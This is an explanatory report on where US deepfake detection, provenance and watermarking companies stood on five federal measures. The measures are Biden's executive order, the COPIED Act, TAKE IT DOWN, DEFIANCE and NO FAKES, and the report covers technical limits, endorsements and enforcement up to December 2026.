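# Where deepfake detection and provenance companies stood on US federal deepfake measures

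## The companies, the five measures and what counts as a position

A deepfake is an image, audio recording or video made or altered with AI to pass for a real recording of a person or event. Since 2023 the US federal government has tried to deal with deepfakes through technical standards for marking and recognising AI-made media, laws against sexual deepfakes, and a proposed right over copies of one's own face and voice. The five main measures are the content-authentication provisions of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the COPIED Act, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the DEFIANCE Act and the NO FAKES Act.

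Companies that sell deepfake detection and provenance tools have a stake in the law, because a duty to label or remove deepfakes gives others a reason to buy those tools. They also know better than most legislators what the tools can and cannot do, so their views on the five measures are useful.

### One clip, five tools

Suppose a fraudster uses a commercial AI video generator to make a fake twenty-second clip of a well-known singer recommending an investment scheme, and posts it on a social media platform.

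Provenance tools work from the moment someone makes the file. The main open standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group founded in 2021. A generator that follows the standard attaches a record of which tool made the clip and what edits came later. The record includes a hash, a number computed from the clip itself, and the generator's operator signs the record cryptographically. If anyone then alters the clip or the record, verification fails. Viewers see the record as Content Credentials, an icon they can tap for details.

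The record is vulnerable because it travels alongside the picture, not inside it. In *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, a written statement for the provenance company Truepic, Ibrahim (2023) complained that most social media platforms strip such data from the files people post. The fraudster could also pick an open-source generator that attaches no record. Even an intact record does not prove that the content is true. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, that it shows the file has not changed since signing, and that the viewer still has to decide whether to trust the signer. The makers of generators, cameras and editing software pay for provenance tools, as do businesses that must rely on photographs from strangers, such as insurers and lenders.

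A watermark is a slight change that the generator makes to pixels or sound, in a pattern that people do not notice but a matching decoder can read. Because it is part of the content, it can survive an upload that strips the attached provenance record. Ibrahim argued that a watermark works well when one platform alone holds the decoder, but that other platforms then cannot read it, and that a public decoder helps bad actors remove or forge the mark. Truepic sells a rival technique, but Young and colleagues at Microsoft share part of the concern, and expect skilled attackers to be able to remove even the most robust watermarks. They favour using watermarks and provenance records together, with the watermark containing an identifier for looking up a record that has been lost. Generator companies pay for watermarking, as do broadcasters and brand owners who want to trace their own material.

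Fingerprinting finds copies of a file without adding anything to it. Once someone has reported the singer's clip, the platform computes a compact code from it and compares new uploads with that code. A "soft" fingerprint changes little or not at all after minor edits, so it catches slightly changed copies as well as exact ones. Fingerprinting does not show whether the first clip was fake, and a second fake of the same singer would have a different fingerprint. Different files sometimes produce matching codes, so Young and colleagues recommend that a person review the matches. Platforms bear most of the cost, and many already use the method to find known illegal images.

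Detection software analyses a file for traces of AI generation and returns a verdict or a score, without needing cooperation from whoever made the file. Young and colleagues call detection a last resort for media that has escaped the other techniques, and the main line of defence against people who misuse open-source generators. They speculate that accuracy could reach about 95% when the detector's developers know the generator and nobody has tried to fool the detector. Research they cite put the precision of off-the-shelf image detectors below 70% on difficult test sets, and deliberate attacks have cut the share of deepfakes some detectors catch to below 30%. Audio deepfakes are hard to detect because languages, accents and recording quality vary so much. As a detector becomes more reliable, people trust it more, so the deepfakes it still misses can do more harm. Banks, call centres, platforms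 and government agencies pay for detection, usually because they have to decide quickly whether a file or a caller is genuine.

A likeness-monitoring company keeps reference images and recordings of a client, such as a singer, searches platforms for unauthorised uses of that person's face or voice, and asks the platforms to remove them. The singer, or an agent or record label, pays for the service. The company acts only after a clip has appeared, and it depends on the platform being willing or legally required to take the clip down.

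*Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a report from the federal standards agency NIST, concluded that none of the technical approaches it reviewed is a comprehensive solution on its own. A law can therefore favour one product over another. A rule requiring AI developers to mark their output creates customers for provenance and watermarking products, while a duty on platforms to remove certain deepfakes helps detection companies more.

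### Who sells what

Reality Defender, Hive and Pindrop sell deepfake detection. Reality Defender analyses video, images and audio for businesses and governments. Hive grew out of automated content moderation, and it offers its detectors alongside other tools that platforms use to screen uploads. Pindrop specialises in voices, mainly helping call centres check that a caller is a real person and is who they claim to be.

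Truepic works on provenance. Its software signs a photograph or video at the moment of capture, which Ibrahim argued is when a system can best verify the data being recorded. Truepic and Microsoft built a system for documenting war damage in Ukraine, and an anti-corruption group there used it to record the destruction of more than 600 cultural heritage sites. Truepic also belongs to the C2PA, a standards body whose other members include Adobe, Microsoft, Intel, Sony and the BBC.

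Digimarc and Verance make watermarks, Verance mostly for film and television sound. Digimarc co-chairs the C2PA coalition's watermarking task force and sells watermarks that reconnect a file to Content Credentials it has lost. In *Making Generative AI Safer*, a post on Digimarc's site, Guinard and Rodriguez (2026) say the European Union's AI Act, which requires machine-readable marking of AI output, is driving adoption of the C2PA standard. They also invite readers to learn how Digimarc can help them comply with the Act.

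Vermillio and Loti AI sell likeness monitoring. Their obvious clients are performers and other public figures, though both companies say the problem also affects ordinary people.

All of these sellers are specialist companies, which means that detection, provenance, watermarking or likeness monitoring is their main business. Five diversified companies build similar tools alongside much larger product lines:

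- Adobe attaches Content Credentials to images from its Firefly generator and supports them in its creative software.
- Microsoft co-founded the C2PA and has built its own detectors.
- Google makes a watermark called SynthID, builds C2PA provenance into its Pixel 10 phone and owns YouTube.
- Intel belongs to the C2PA, and its researchers developed a detector called FakeCatcher.
- IBM is the loosest fit, since it mainly sells software, AI and consulting to other businesses.

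A specialist company that endorses a bill usually stands to gain customers from regulation and has few products that the bill would restrict. Google would have interests on both sides of several of these measures, because it makes authentication tools and owns a platform that has to handle complaints. Adobe and Microsoft offer image generators, so a rule about marking AI output would bind them directly. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell how a diversified company weighed its competing interests when it decided to support a bill.

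### The five measures in December 2026

| Measure | What it does | Whom it binds | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023), content-authentication provisions | Ordered federal work on standards and guidance for authenticating, labelling and detecting AI-made content | Federal agencies | Revoked 20 January 2025 |
| COPIED Act (S. 1396) | Would have NIST develop standards for provenance, watermarking and detection, and ban tampering with provenance information | Providers of certain AI tools; platforms and others who handle marked content | Pending; sent to Senate Commerce Committee 9 April 2025 |
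| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, deepfakes included, and requires their removal within 48 hours of a valid request | People who publish the images; platforms | Law since 19 May 2025; removal duty in force since 19 May 2026 |
| DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837) | Would let people shown in sexual deepfakes sue for damages | People who knowingly make, share or solicit the images, or hold them intending to share | Passed Senate 13 January 2026; no House vote |
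| NO FAKES Act (S. 4591) | Would create a right over digital replicas, realistic computer-made versions of a person's voice or appearance | People and companies that distribute replicas; platforms that knowingly host them | On Senate calendar since 24 June 2026; no floor vote |

Of the five measures, only TAKE IT DOWN is a statute in force. President Trump signed it the same day Common Sense Media issued its *Statement on the Signing of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), and platforms had a year to prepare for the removal duty. *Congress Must Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* (Green, 2026), a campaigner's petition update, marked the day that duty began and directed victims to the Federal Trade Commission's complaints site.

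The three bills will lapse unless both chambers pass them before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, even if the Senate has already done so. An earlier version of DEFIANCE lapsed this way after the Senate passed it in 2024 and the House did not, so its sponsors had to reintroduce it. The Senate's current bill was still waiting at the House desk on 2 December 2026, according to Semblen's tracking page, *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*. A separate House version, H.R. 3562, was in the Judiciary Committee in October, according to the chief executive of Reality Defender (Colman (2026), in *The DEFIANCE Act*).

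NO FAKES cleared the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously on 18 June, and BillTrack50 (2026) lists its last action as placement on the Senate calendar six days later. That summer, the lobbyist Claudia James (2026) wrote in *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* that the House committee had not acted on the companion bill. She thought the bill might still pass as part of year-end spending legislation, which has sometimes included intellectual property bills, as the Consolidated Appropriations Act of 2021 did with three. COPIED has made the least progress, and as of June 2026 Congress Docket's *Content Origin Protection and Integrity from Edited and Deepfaked Media Act* (2025) showed only its introduction and referral to committee fourteen months earlier.

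### What counts as evidence of a position

The documents that show a company's position differ in how firmly they commit the company to it and how much of its reasoning they reveal.

A signed comment letter ranks highest as evidence of a company's position. The company sends it to an agency or committee about a particular proposal, and can support one provision while objecting to another. Someone with authority to speak for the company signs it. NIST drew on responses to a public request for information when it wrote its 2024 report, and such responses can show in detail what a company wanted from the executive order.

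Testimony comes next. It also gives reasons under a named person's authority, but the committee chooses the subject, which may be wider than any bill. Ibrahim's statement, for example, explains at length why Truepic preferred an open provenance standard to watermarks alone, and it cites the executive order approvingly as part of a trend towards transparency. But it cannot establish Truepic's position on the COPIED Act, which senators did not introduce until the following year.

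The endorsement list that a bill's sponsors publish is good evidence that a company supported the bill, but poor evidence of why. The list in Sen. Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes Passes* (2026) names 38 organisations behind NO FAKES. They include Vermillio, which would probably gain business if people had a federal right to enforce; record companies that want to protect their artists; and OpenAI and YouTube, which might prefer one national rule to many state ones. Those motives are guesses that cannot be tested from the list. IBM, Vermillio, Hive, YouTube and OpenAI were also on the 2025 list in Sen. Amy Klobuchar's *Klobuchar, Coons, Blackburn, and Colleagues Reintroduce Bipartisan NO FAKES Act*. The sponsors revised the bill in May 2026, adding among other things a procedure for contesting removals, but the lists don't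 show whether any of the five asked for the revisions or merely accepted them.

Company blog posts rank a little lower, because a company can edit a post at any time and often writes it partly to attract customers. But a post can be more useful than a list for understanding a company's reasons. In *Standing for Protection*, Vermillio wrote that it had "offered guidance on" NO FAKES as well as supporting it, and the list could not have shown that guidance. A post's date also needs checking. YouTube published its statement of support for the 2025 version of NO FAKES, and only the later list shows that it supports the bill now before the Senate.

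Membership of a coalition or trade association is weak evidence of a company's own position. The US Chamber of Commerce sent a signed letter backing TAKE IT DOWN (Crenshaw (2025), in *C TEC Take It Down Support*), but a member company may have disagreed or never considered the bill. Likewise, Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association called NO FAKES "too broad" and preferred the narrower DEFIANCE Act, but attributing that view to a particular software company requires a statement from the company itself.

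Silence is the weakest evidence of a company's position. A company may be missing from a list of supporters because it opposes the bill, but it may also have no policy staff, make products the bill doesn't affect, want to avoid taking sides between customers, or never have been asked. The sponsors may also have left it out. The COPIED Act release, Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Blackburn, Heinrich Reintroduce Bipartisan Bill to Increase Transparency, Combat AI Deepfakes*, lists supporters under the heading "Major Endorsements", so the list may be incomplete. Reading absence as opposition would have been wrong for Loti AI, which is not on the June 2026 list for NO FAKES. Its founder and chief executive, Luke Arrigoni, had welcomed the bill's introduction as "a turning point in AI accountability" in Loti AI's *The NO FAKES Act Returns to Congress with Industry Support*.

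## Content-authentication standards: the 2023 executive order and the COPIED Act

Section 4.5 of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, gave the Commerce Department 240 days to report on the standards and tools available for tracking where content came from and for labelling and detecting synthetic content. The report also had to cover ways to stop generative AI from producing child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people. Within 180 days of finishing it, Commerce had to issue guidance on authentication and detection tools. The White House budget office then had another 180 days to tell agencies how to label and authenticate their own content. The council that writes federal purchasing rules had to consider changing them to match.

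Section 4.5 did not require Adobe, Google or any other private company to label anything. Its later steps mattered commercially because a government that signs its own photographs and videos is a large customer, and new purchasing rules might have imposed similar requirements on contractors.

NIST, part of the Commerce Department, was responsible for the report. According to NIST's *Synthetic Content* page, the agency released a draft, numbered AI 100-4, on 29 April 2024 and took comments until 2 June. The final version came out on 20 November, and DataGuidance's *AI Safety Institute publishes NIST AI 100-4 on Transparency and Synthetic Content* (2024) describes its approaches as voluntary.

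President Trump revoked the order two months later, on 20 January 2025. The budget office's labelling instructions would not have been due until June, even if every agency had met its deadline. According to *White House Seeks Public Comment on U.S. AI Strategy* (4A's, 2025), the new administration asked instead for a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

NIST's report stayed in use after the order was revoked, because a technical overview doesn't depend on an order. The Department of Defense's guidance *Content Credentials*, dated nine days later, refers readers to the report for a fuller account of provenance techniques. It also argues that trust in media will depend on secure and widespread adoption of common practices, including by defence contractors. The government still recommended provenance, but section 4.5 no longer required any agency to use it.

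### What the companies asked for

NIST asked for comments twice. In the first round, in February 2024, it received letters from Adobe, Digimarc, Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Truepic, Verance and the C2PA (NIST, 2024). Adobe, Digimarc, Intel, Truepic, Verance and the C2PA also commented on the draft report, as did Pindrop (NIST, 2024). Reality Defender, Hive, Vermillio and Loti AI appear on neither list of commenters. Most of the companies that took part therefore mark content, and Pindrop was the only detection specialist.

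Verance and Digimarc both wanted the government to care as much about authentic media as about synthetic media. Verance published its full letter on the draft. Digimarc's views are clearest in two statements its chief executive, Riley McCormack, made in autumn 2023.

Verance (2024) argued that if only AI-made content carries a label, people will assume that anything unlabelled is genuine. That helps anyone who makes disinformation with an open-source generator that attaches no label. Verance proposed that governments, news organisations and other trustworthy sources mark their material too, until a missing mark became a reason for caution, like a missing lock icon in a web browser. But while most honest photographers and newsrooms still publish unmarked files, viewers who distrust those files will distrust a great deal of genuine material.

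On the day Biden signed the order, Digimarc's CEO, Riley McCormack, supported its "bold action" and praised it for recognising the value of authenticating all content (McCormack, 2023, *Statement from Digimarc CEO, Riley McCormack, on Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*). But he complained that it dealt with detecting synthetic content and not with how anyone would recognise authentic content. Central banks, which have long used Digimarc's technology, follow a similar principle when they put security features in genuine banknotes. Marking authentic media would also give watermark sellers a much larger market, since it would add every camera, phone and newsroom to the AI generators.

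Verance asked for a fairly narrow technical correction. The draft explained how a fingerprint can point to a provenance record in a database, but not that a watermark can do the same. Verance noted that American broadcasters already used watermarks this way, under a published standard that NIST had cited only in part.

McCormack was more combative, calling metadata, the attached information that Content Credentials rely on, "noticeably insecure" because anyone can remove it from a file, however well it is signed. He argued that a proper watermark must be machine-readable, unchangeable, spread across the whole file, able to survive damage, and encrypted, and that nobody should build one with open-source technology. An official standard along those lines would have suited Digimarc and shut out some competitors.

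Truepic had criticised watermarks in 2023, but by the following year its position was close to Digimarc's. Its head of public affairs, Mounir Ibrahim, told senators that signed records, watermarks and fingerprints complement one another, and McCormack also recommended using watermarks and metadata together. Microsoft's 2026 research favoured the same combination. Truepic and Digimarc still differed mainly over which layer matters most, and each favoured the layer that matched its own product.

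Verance also thought NIST was worrying about the wrong attack. It argued that forging a mark can make disinformation appear to come from a trusted broadcaster, while removing one only leaves an unlabelled file, which would look suspicious in a mature system. Verance complained that the draft cited several studies as evidence on both attacks when all of them dealt with removal, and that it examined the threats to watermarks but not those to metadata and fingerprints. As a watermark company, Verance had an interest in making the second complaint, but forgery is a real gap, and it reappears in the COPIED Act.

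### What the COPIED Act would require

Senators Maria Cantwell, Marsha Blackburn and Martin Heinrich introduced the COPIED Act in July 2024 and reintroduced it in April 2025 as S. 1396. The bill would give NIST's work on synthetic content a basis in statute, which a president could not revoke, and add duties for private companies.

Under the 2025 bill, the head of NIST would set up a public-private partnership to develop voluntary standards for provenance, watermarking and detection. NIST would also fund research, run a public education campaign, and organise prize competitions with the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation. This part of the bill offers something to every kind of company that sells authentication tools, including detection companies.

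Starting two years after enactment, anyone who commercially offers a tool mainly for making synthetic content would have to let users attach a provenance record identifying the result as synthetic. Makers of tools for creating or substantially editing copyrightable works, such as photo editors, would also have to offer a provenance record, so the bill covers authentic media much as Verance and Digimarc wanted. If a user chose to attach a record, the toolmaker would have to take reasonable security measures to keep it machine-readable and hard to remove. Adobe's tools already offer such records, so this requirement would probably change little for the company.

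The proposed ban on stripping provenance records is broader for large platforms than for people in general. An individual would break the law by knowingly removing or altering a record to further an unfair or deceptive commercial practice. A platform with at least $50 million in annual revenue, or 25 million monthly users for three months of the preceding year, would break it by removing a record for any reason except security research. Such a platform would also break the law by separating the record from the content so that users could not access it. The platform rule would address Truepic's 2023 complaint that social media platforms strip provenance data from uploads, but it would not require platforms to show a label on screen.

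The ban also doesn't directly address forgery, the attack that worried Verance more. The bill prohibits removing, altering, tampering with or disabling provenance information. Attaching a false record to a file that never had one doesn't clearly count as any of these, although other laws against fraud might apply.

The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general would enforce the act. Copyright owners could also sue over stripped provenance records, or over AI training that broke the bill's rules, and could recover compensation and legal costs. They could not sue a toolmaker for failing to offer provenance. The Senate Commerce Committee's one-page summary, *The Content Origin Protection and Integrity from Edited and Deepfaked Media Act* (2025), also mentions lawsuits over impersonation, but the bill contains no rule against impersonation.

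COPIED would therefore do little for the singer in the fake investment clip. The fraudster would decline the provenance record offered by the video generator, and the singer could not sue under the bill over the use of their face. But the singer's record company could mark genuine recordings, then sue a platform that stripped the marks or an AI developer that trained on the recordings without permission.

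The bill's best-known supporters are groups with that kind of interest: the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, the Recording Industry Association of America, songwriters' organisations, news publishers and broadcasters. None of the specialist or diversified companies compared here appears to have publicly endorsed either version.

### Training AI on marked content

The bill's limit on AI training is the part most likely to divide companies that sell authentication tools. It would bar anyone from knowingly using a copyrightable work with a provenance record to train an AI system for commercial purposes, or to generate synthetic content, without the owner's "express, informed consent". The developer would also have to follow the owner's terms, including any on payment. The limit also covers works whose provenance record the developer should know was unlawfully removed.

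In a product announcement, Adobe (2024) described a setting that lets creators state in their Content Credentials that they do not want generative AI models trained on their work. Adobe was trying to persuade other developers to respect the setting, and Spawning, a company that collects such opt-outs, had agreed to recognise it. Adobe wrote that it trained Firefly, its image generator, on licensed content from its Adobe Stock library, which would not accept images marked with this opt-out.

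Adobe's system requires creators to object if they don't want their work used for AI training, whereas the COPIED Act would require commercial developers to get permission before training on a copyrightable work with any provenance record attached.

The bill's effects on Adobe are a matter of inference. Photographers would have a new legal reason to use Content Credentials, and developers who had trained on images scraped from the web would face legal claims, which Adobe's licences might help it avoid. But Stock contributors could argue that their licences did not amount to express, informed consent to AI training. A customer who fed someone else's marked photograph into Firefly might also create a legal problem. Adobe could reasonably like the ban on stripping provenance information and dislike the limit on training, or decide that the whole bill was good for business.

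Google and Microsoft may face a sharper conflict because they both promote the C2PA standard and build AI models that need large amounts of training data. If COPIED became law, adding a Content Credential to a copyrightable work would make that work harder for them to train on.

Digimarc doesn't have that problem, because it doesn't sell a generative model. In *The need for standardization and ubiquity in the use of digital watermarks*, a statement to a Senate forum, McCormack (2023) argued that watermarks could help keep creators' work out of AI training unless they had agreed to it and been paid. He had already called for software that would check for watermarks before an AI developer ingested content. This is the closest any of these companies came to asking for COPIED's training limit, eight months before the bill existed. McCormack addressed the statement to four senators, including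 Heinrich, who later became one of the bill's sponsors. That is suggestive, but it does not establish that Digimarc influenced the bill or supports it.

### Whether provenance should be compulsory

Companies differed over how far the law should force toolmakers to attach provenance records and platforms to pass them on.

Adobe preferred that governments encourage the use of content authentication. In slides for the National Conference of State Legislatures, Adobe (2024) described the C2PA standard as "opt-in technology" and emphasised that creators should never have to reveal their identity. It asked governments to use Content Credentials themselves and to make the public more aware of them.

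Microsoft wanted more from Congress, recommending in a 2024 white paper, *Protecting the public from abusive AI-generated content*, that lawmakers require providers of AI systems to label synthetic content with state-of-the-art provenance tools. The rule would bind Microsoft's own image generators, but it would also bind competitors that had not yet invested in provenance, so it would not necessarily put Microsoft at a disadvantage.

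McCormack's position was somewhere between these. He wanted device manufacturers to include watermarking in a routine software update, so that phones and computers would mark synthetic content when it was made and let creators of authentic content choose to mark theirs. He wrote about manufacturers agreeing to this rather than Congress requiring it, although he also told senators that AI needed "enforceable guardrails".

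Truepic's Ibrahim testified before a Senate Commerce subcommittee on 19 November 2024. In the printed record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams* (2025), Senator Ben Ray Luján asks whether displaying provenance information should remain voluntary. Ibrahim agreed that it should for authentic photographs and videos, because people should be free to decide whether to attach credentials to their own pictures. For generative AI he favoured "a slightly different approach", and described systems that sign everything they produce. This answer addressed who attaches provenance information, although Luján had asked about displaying it.

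Luján asked again in writing, this time specifying whether disclosure by platforms should be voluntary or mandatory. Ibrahim replied that it was "essential" for platforms to pass provenance information on to users. He wrote that they should always make clear whether content came from a camera or an AI system, but could use their discretion over details such as time and location. He did not say whether the law should require any of this. Luján put the same question to Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports, who supported mandates for both platforms and generative AI companies.

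Other parts of Ibrahim's testimony suggest that he preferred incentives. He recommended grants and tax breaks for companies that invest in fraud prevention, "without imposing new mandates or regulatory burdens", and thought the European Union's AI Act might go too far for Americans. He also acknowledged a weakness in the voluntary approach. Insurers and credit bureaus adopt provenance because fraud costs them money, but dating, home-rental and person-to-person sales sites had faced no financial rewards or consequences that would push them to do the same.

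In his opening remarks at the hearing, the subcommittee's chair, John Hickenlooper, described the COPIED Act as creating enforceable rules against manipulating labels and noted that the committee had not yet considered it. Ibrahim took no position on the bill, either in person or in writing. Its ban on stripping provenance records would help achieve what he called essential, but the bill is weaker in one respect than the arrangement he described, because it would let people who use AI generators decline the provenance record.

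Ibrahim also warned in written answers that a fraudster can play a fake voice through a speaker, record it on a device that signs its recordings, and obtain valid credentials for the result. Truepic can often recognise the same trick with images, but Ibrahim wrote that no reasonably accurate method exists for audio. Truepic therefore offers credentials for real-world audio only within closed systems, where a business treats them as one piece of evidence among several. COPIED's requirements for audio tools would not be limited to closed systems.

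Detection companies asked for a different kind of mandate. Pindrop recommended that any AI system handling sensitive information be required to check that it is dealing with a live person, according to Biometric Update's *Deepfake threats reveal contradictions in Trump administration’s AI governance plan*. Pindrop also wanted real-time deepfake detection in anti-money-laundering checks. Either rule would give banks and call centres a reason to buy Pindrop's products.

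Ben Colman of Reality Defender had made a broader demand on 16 April 2024, at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on election deepfakes. Zohaib Ahmed of Resemble AI, which sells voice cloning as well as detection, and Rijul Gupta of the detection company DeepMedia also testified. In his written testimony, Colman dismissed the platforms' practice of asking users to label their own AI content, because nothing happened to users who ignored the request. He supported the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, a separate bill on election deepfakes, and urged Congress to "mandate the removal" of dangerous ones. He also called for laws to enforce detection wherever Americans consume content. His main argument was that deepfakes aimed at elections in Taiwan and Slovenia had reached millions of people in minutes, while exposing them took hours or days.

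A duty to detect deepfakes would benefit Reality Defender, but Colman's point about speed is still a good one. Accuracy is the harder problem. Hany Farid, a Berkeley computer scientist who testified alongside Ibrahim in November, said detectors are 90% to 95% accurate "on a good day" and told the senators that platforms receive billions of uploads daily. At 95% accuracy, a detector would misjudge 50 million files per billion checked, and a platform legally required to remove deepfakes would have to decide what to do with each file the detector flagged.

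## Sexual deepfakes: the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the DEFIANCE Act

Congress avoided much of the problem of detection accuracy for sexual deepfakes by relying on the person pictured to report them. The TAKE IT DOWN Act requires a platform to remove a reported intimate image whether it is real or fake, so the platform doesn't have to work out whether AI made it. The DEFIANCE Act would let victims of fakes sue the people responsible.

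In a hypothetical case, a 20-year-old student's former classmate runs one of her holiday photos through a "nudify" app, which turns a picture of a clothed person into a realistic nude. He posts the result on a social media platform from an anonymous account and sends it to a friend who had asked for it.

### Getting the picture removed

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish a realistic sexual deepfake of an identifiable adult online without that person's consent, if the publisher intends to cause psychological, financial or reputational harm or the publication causes it. An offender can go to prison for up to two years, and the court must order restitution. Threatening to publish a fake to frighten or extort someone is also a crime, but making one is not. Federal prosecutors decide whether to bring a case.

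The student's quicker option is to request removal. She, or someone she authorises, sends the platform a signed notice that identifies the picture and states her good-faith belief that she did not consent to it. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the picture and make reasonable efforts to find and remove "any known identical copies".

Fingerprinting is the obvious way to find those copies. A detector adds little, because the platform already has the file and the complaint. A cropped version may not count as identical, however, and if the classmate makes a new fake from another photo, the student must find and report that one too. A likeness-monitoring company could find and report fakes for her, since the act lets an authorised person file the request. Loti AI and Vermillio may therefore have more to gain from the removal duty than Reality Defender or Truepic.

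### Enforcement since May 2026

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the removal duty. A platform that breaks it faces civil penalties of $53,088 per violation, according to the law firm Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). Shortly before the duty took effect on 19 May 2026, the FTC sent compliance reminders to companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X, as ABA Journal reported in *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*. On 19 May the FTC opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore valid requests or offer no way to make them. In its guidance, the FTC recommended that platforms give each request a number so that victims could track it, and told them to be ready to demonstrate compliance.

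The FTC also sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudify tools. The companies appeared to be breaking the law because victims had no way to request the removal of images from their platforms, but the letters were not a formal finding that any company had violated the act. They concerned only the missing removal process. The act does not ban nudify tools, so the app that the classmate used could stay in business by setting up a proper removal process.

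On 23 September the agency published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which tells victims what to do when a platform misses the 48-hour deadline. The agency does not appear to have announced a lawsuit under the removal duty by early December, so it is still unclear how hard platforms must look for copies or how heavily the agency will punish slow ones.

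### The free-speech objection

Critics of the removal duty worry that platforms will take down lawful material. A platform risks a penalty if it ignores a valid request, but the act protects it from liability if it removes a lawful image in good faith. The act gives the person who posted the image no procedure for contesting the removal. The criminal offence excludes images that are a matter of public concern, but the removal duty has no such exception, so a false or mistaken request could suppress a newsworthy photograph.

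Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, raised the concern that platforms have an incentive to remove too much and compared the system to copyright takedowns, according to Machine Herald's *FTC Begins Enforcing the TAKE IT DOWN Act One Year After Enactment* (2026), an AI-written article that drew on reporting by CyberScoop. The FTC also counts messaging services among the platforms covered, but those with end-to-end encryption cannot read what their users send, which makes it hard to search for copies.

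Supporters reply that the voluntary system failed. The anti-sexual-violence organisation RAINN and its co-signers wrote in a letter that no federal law required platforms to remove such images on request, and that victims had repeatedly found social media sites unwilling to prioritise removal. The Senate Commerce Committee quoted the letter in *Broad Coalition Urges Swift Passage of Sen. Cruz's TAKE IT DOWN Act*.

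Both sides could be right, since a short deadline helps real victims but leaves platforms little time to check doubtful requests. Letting users contest a removal afterwards, as the revised NO FAKES Act would, could correct some mistakes without delaying the first takedown. The TAKE IT DOWN Act doesn't require platforms to publish removal figures, so outsiders will struggle to tell how often platforms take down lawful images.

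### Suing the classmate

If the picture were real, the student could already sue under a federal law from 2022. The Senate-passed version of the *DEFIANCE Act of 2025* would extend that law to fakes. She could claim $150,000 without proving her losses, or $250,000 if the picture was connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. Instead, she could claim her actual losses and any profit the classmate made. The court could also award punitive damages, order him to delete the picture, and let her sue under a pseudonym. She would have ten years to file after discovering the picture.

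The bill covers more conduct than TAKE IT DOWN's criminal offence. The student could sue the classmate for making the picture even if he never shared it, provided he knew or recklessly ignored that she had not consented and that making it would probably harm her. She could also sue the friend who asked for the picture, if he knew or recklessly ignored that she had not consented. Someone who received it without asking, and did not intend to pass it on, would not be liable.

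Labelling the picture as AI-generated would not protect the classmate either, because the bill applies even if a label or the context shows that an image is fake. According to the bill's findings, labels do not reduce the harm. Provenance and watermarking companies therefore have less to offer here than against fraud or political disinformation. A provenance record might help the student show which app made the picture, but it would not make the picture less humiliating.

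Removal also doesn't stop the classmate from making another fake. Omny Miranda Martone, who heads the Sexual Violence Prevention Association (SVPA) and is a victim of sexual deepfakes, told a roundtable hosted by the Democratic Women's Caucus that having no route to justice had "led to repeat attacks from the same person". A court order against the maker could help if the victim can identify him.

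DEFIANCE is less contentious on free-speech grounds because it doesn't newly require platforms to remove anything. The Center for Democracy & Technology endorsed the 2024 version, and the digital-rights group Fight for the Future argues in *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* that the bill's specificity keeps online speech safe from censorship. But Senator Cynthia Lummis warned in June 2024 that platforms making good-faith efforts to remove deepfakes could face a flood of lawsuits, according to Semblen. That risk looks small because the bill does not create an exception to Section 230, the law that generally protects platforms from lawsuits over what their users post.

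Open opposition does not seem to explain why the House has yet to vote on DEFIANCE. The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent, and by 2 December Semblen had found no member of either chamber on record against it, although only eight were on record in favour. Garcia's *Paris Hilton joins forces with AOC to push for new law* reported in January that House Speaker Mike Johnson supported it. In July, Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026) relayed a report that Republican leaders were holding it back to deny a victory to its Democratic sponsor, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a possible presidential candidate. That account is secondhand and relies on unnamed sources. Ocasio-Cortez and Paris Hilton, herself a victim, returned to the Capitol on 17 November to call for a vote.

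### Who endorsed the two measures

The Senate Commerce Committee's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act List of Supporting Organizations* has 90 entries. They include Adobe, Microsoft, Google and IBM, four of the five diversified companies. The fifth, Intel, is absent, as are Reality Defender, Truepic, Hive, Pindrop, Digimarc, Verance, Vermillio and Loti AI.

Alecto AI, a small company that works on helping people find intimate images of themselves online, is the closest to a specialist company on the list. The list also includes SWGfL, a British charity that runs StopNCII.org, which lets people create fingerprints of their intimate images on their own devices and share only the fingerprints with participating platforms. The removal duty leaves victims to find the copies, and both organisations work on that problem.

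Two of the diversified companies gave reasons for their support when the Senate Commerce Committee approved an earlier version of the bill in 2024. Microsoft's Fred Humphries said the company supported legislation that would help victims remove harmful content and punish the people responsible. IBM's Christina Montgomery praised the liability for people who distribute or threaten to distribute such images. She did not mention the removal duty, which would have little effect on IBM because it doesn't run a large social media platform.

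Google's support is more interesting because YouTube has to comply, as do Meta and TikTok, which are also on the list. But large platforms already had staff and systems for removing intimate images, and the act gave them legal protection for removals made in good faith. TikTok also wrote that it wanted a uniform federal standard. Supporting the bill was probably less costly for these companies than one would expect from the penalties.

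The list of DEFIANCE endorsers is shorter and includes fewer companies. In *Durbin, Graham Announce First Artificial Intelligence Company Endorsement Of DEFIANCE Act*, a Senate Judiciary Committee release issued after the January vote, the sponsors announced OpenAI's support and named about two dozen other endorsers. These include Microsoft, Mozilla and the dating company Bumble, but no specialist detection or provenance company, nor Adobe, Google, IBM or Intel. The sponsors' description of OpenAI as the first AI company to endorse the bill is accurate only if Microsoft, which also sells AI, isn't counted as one.

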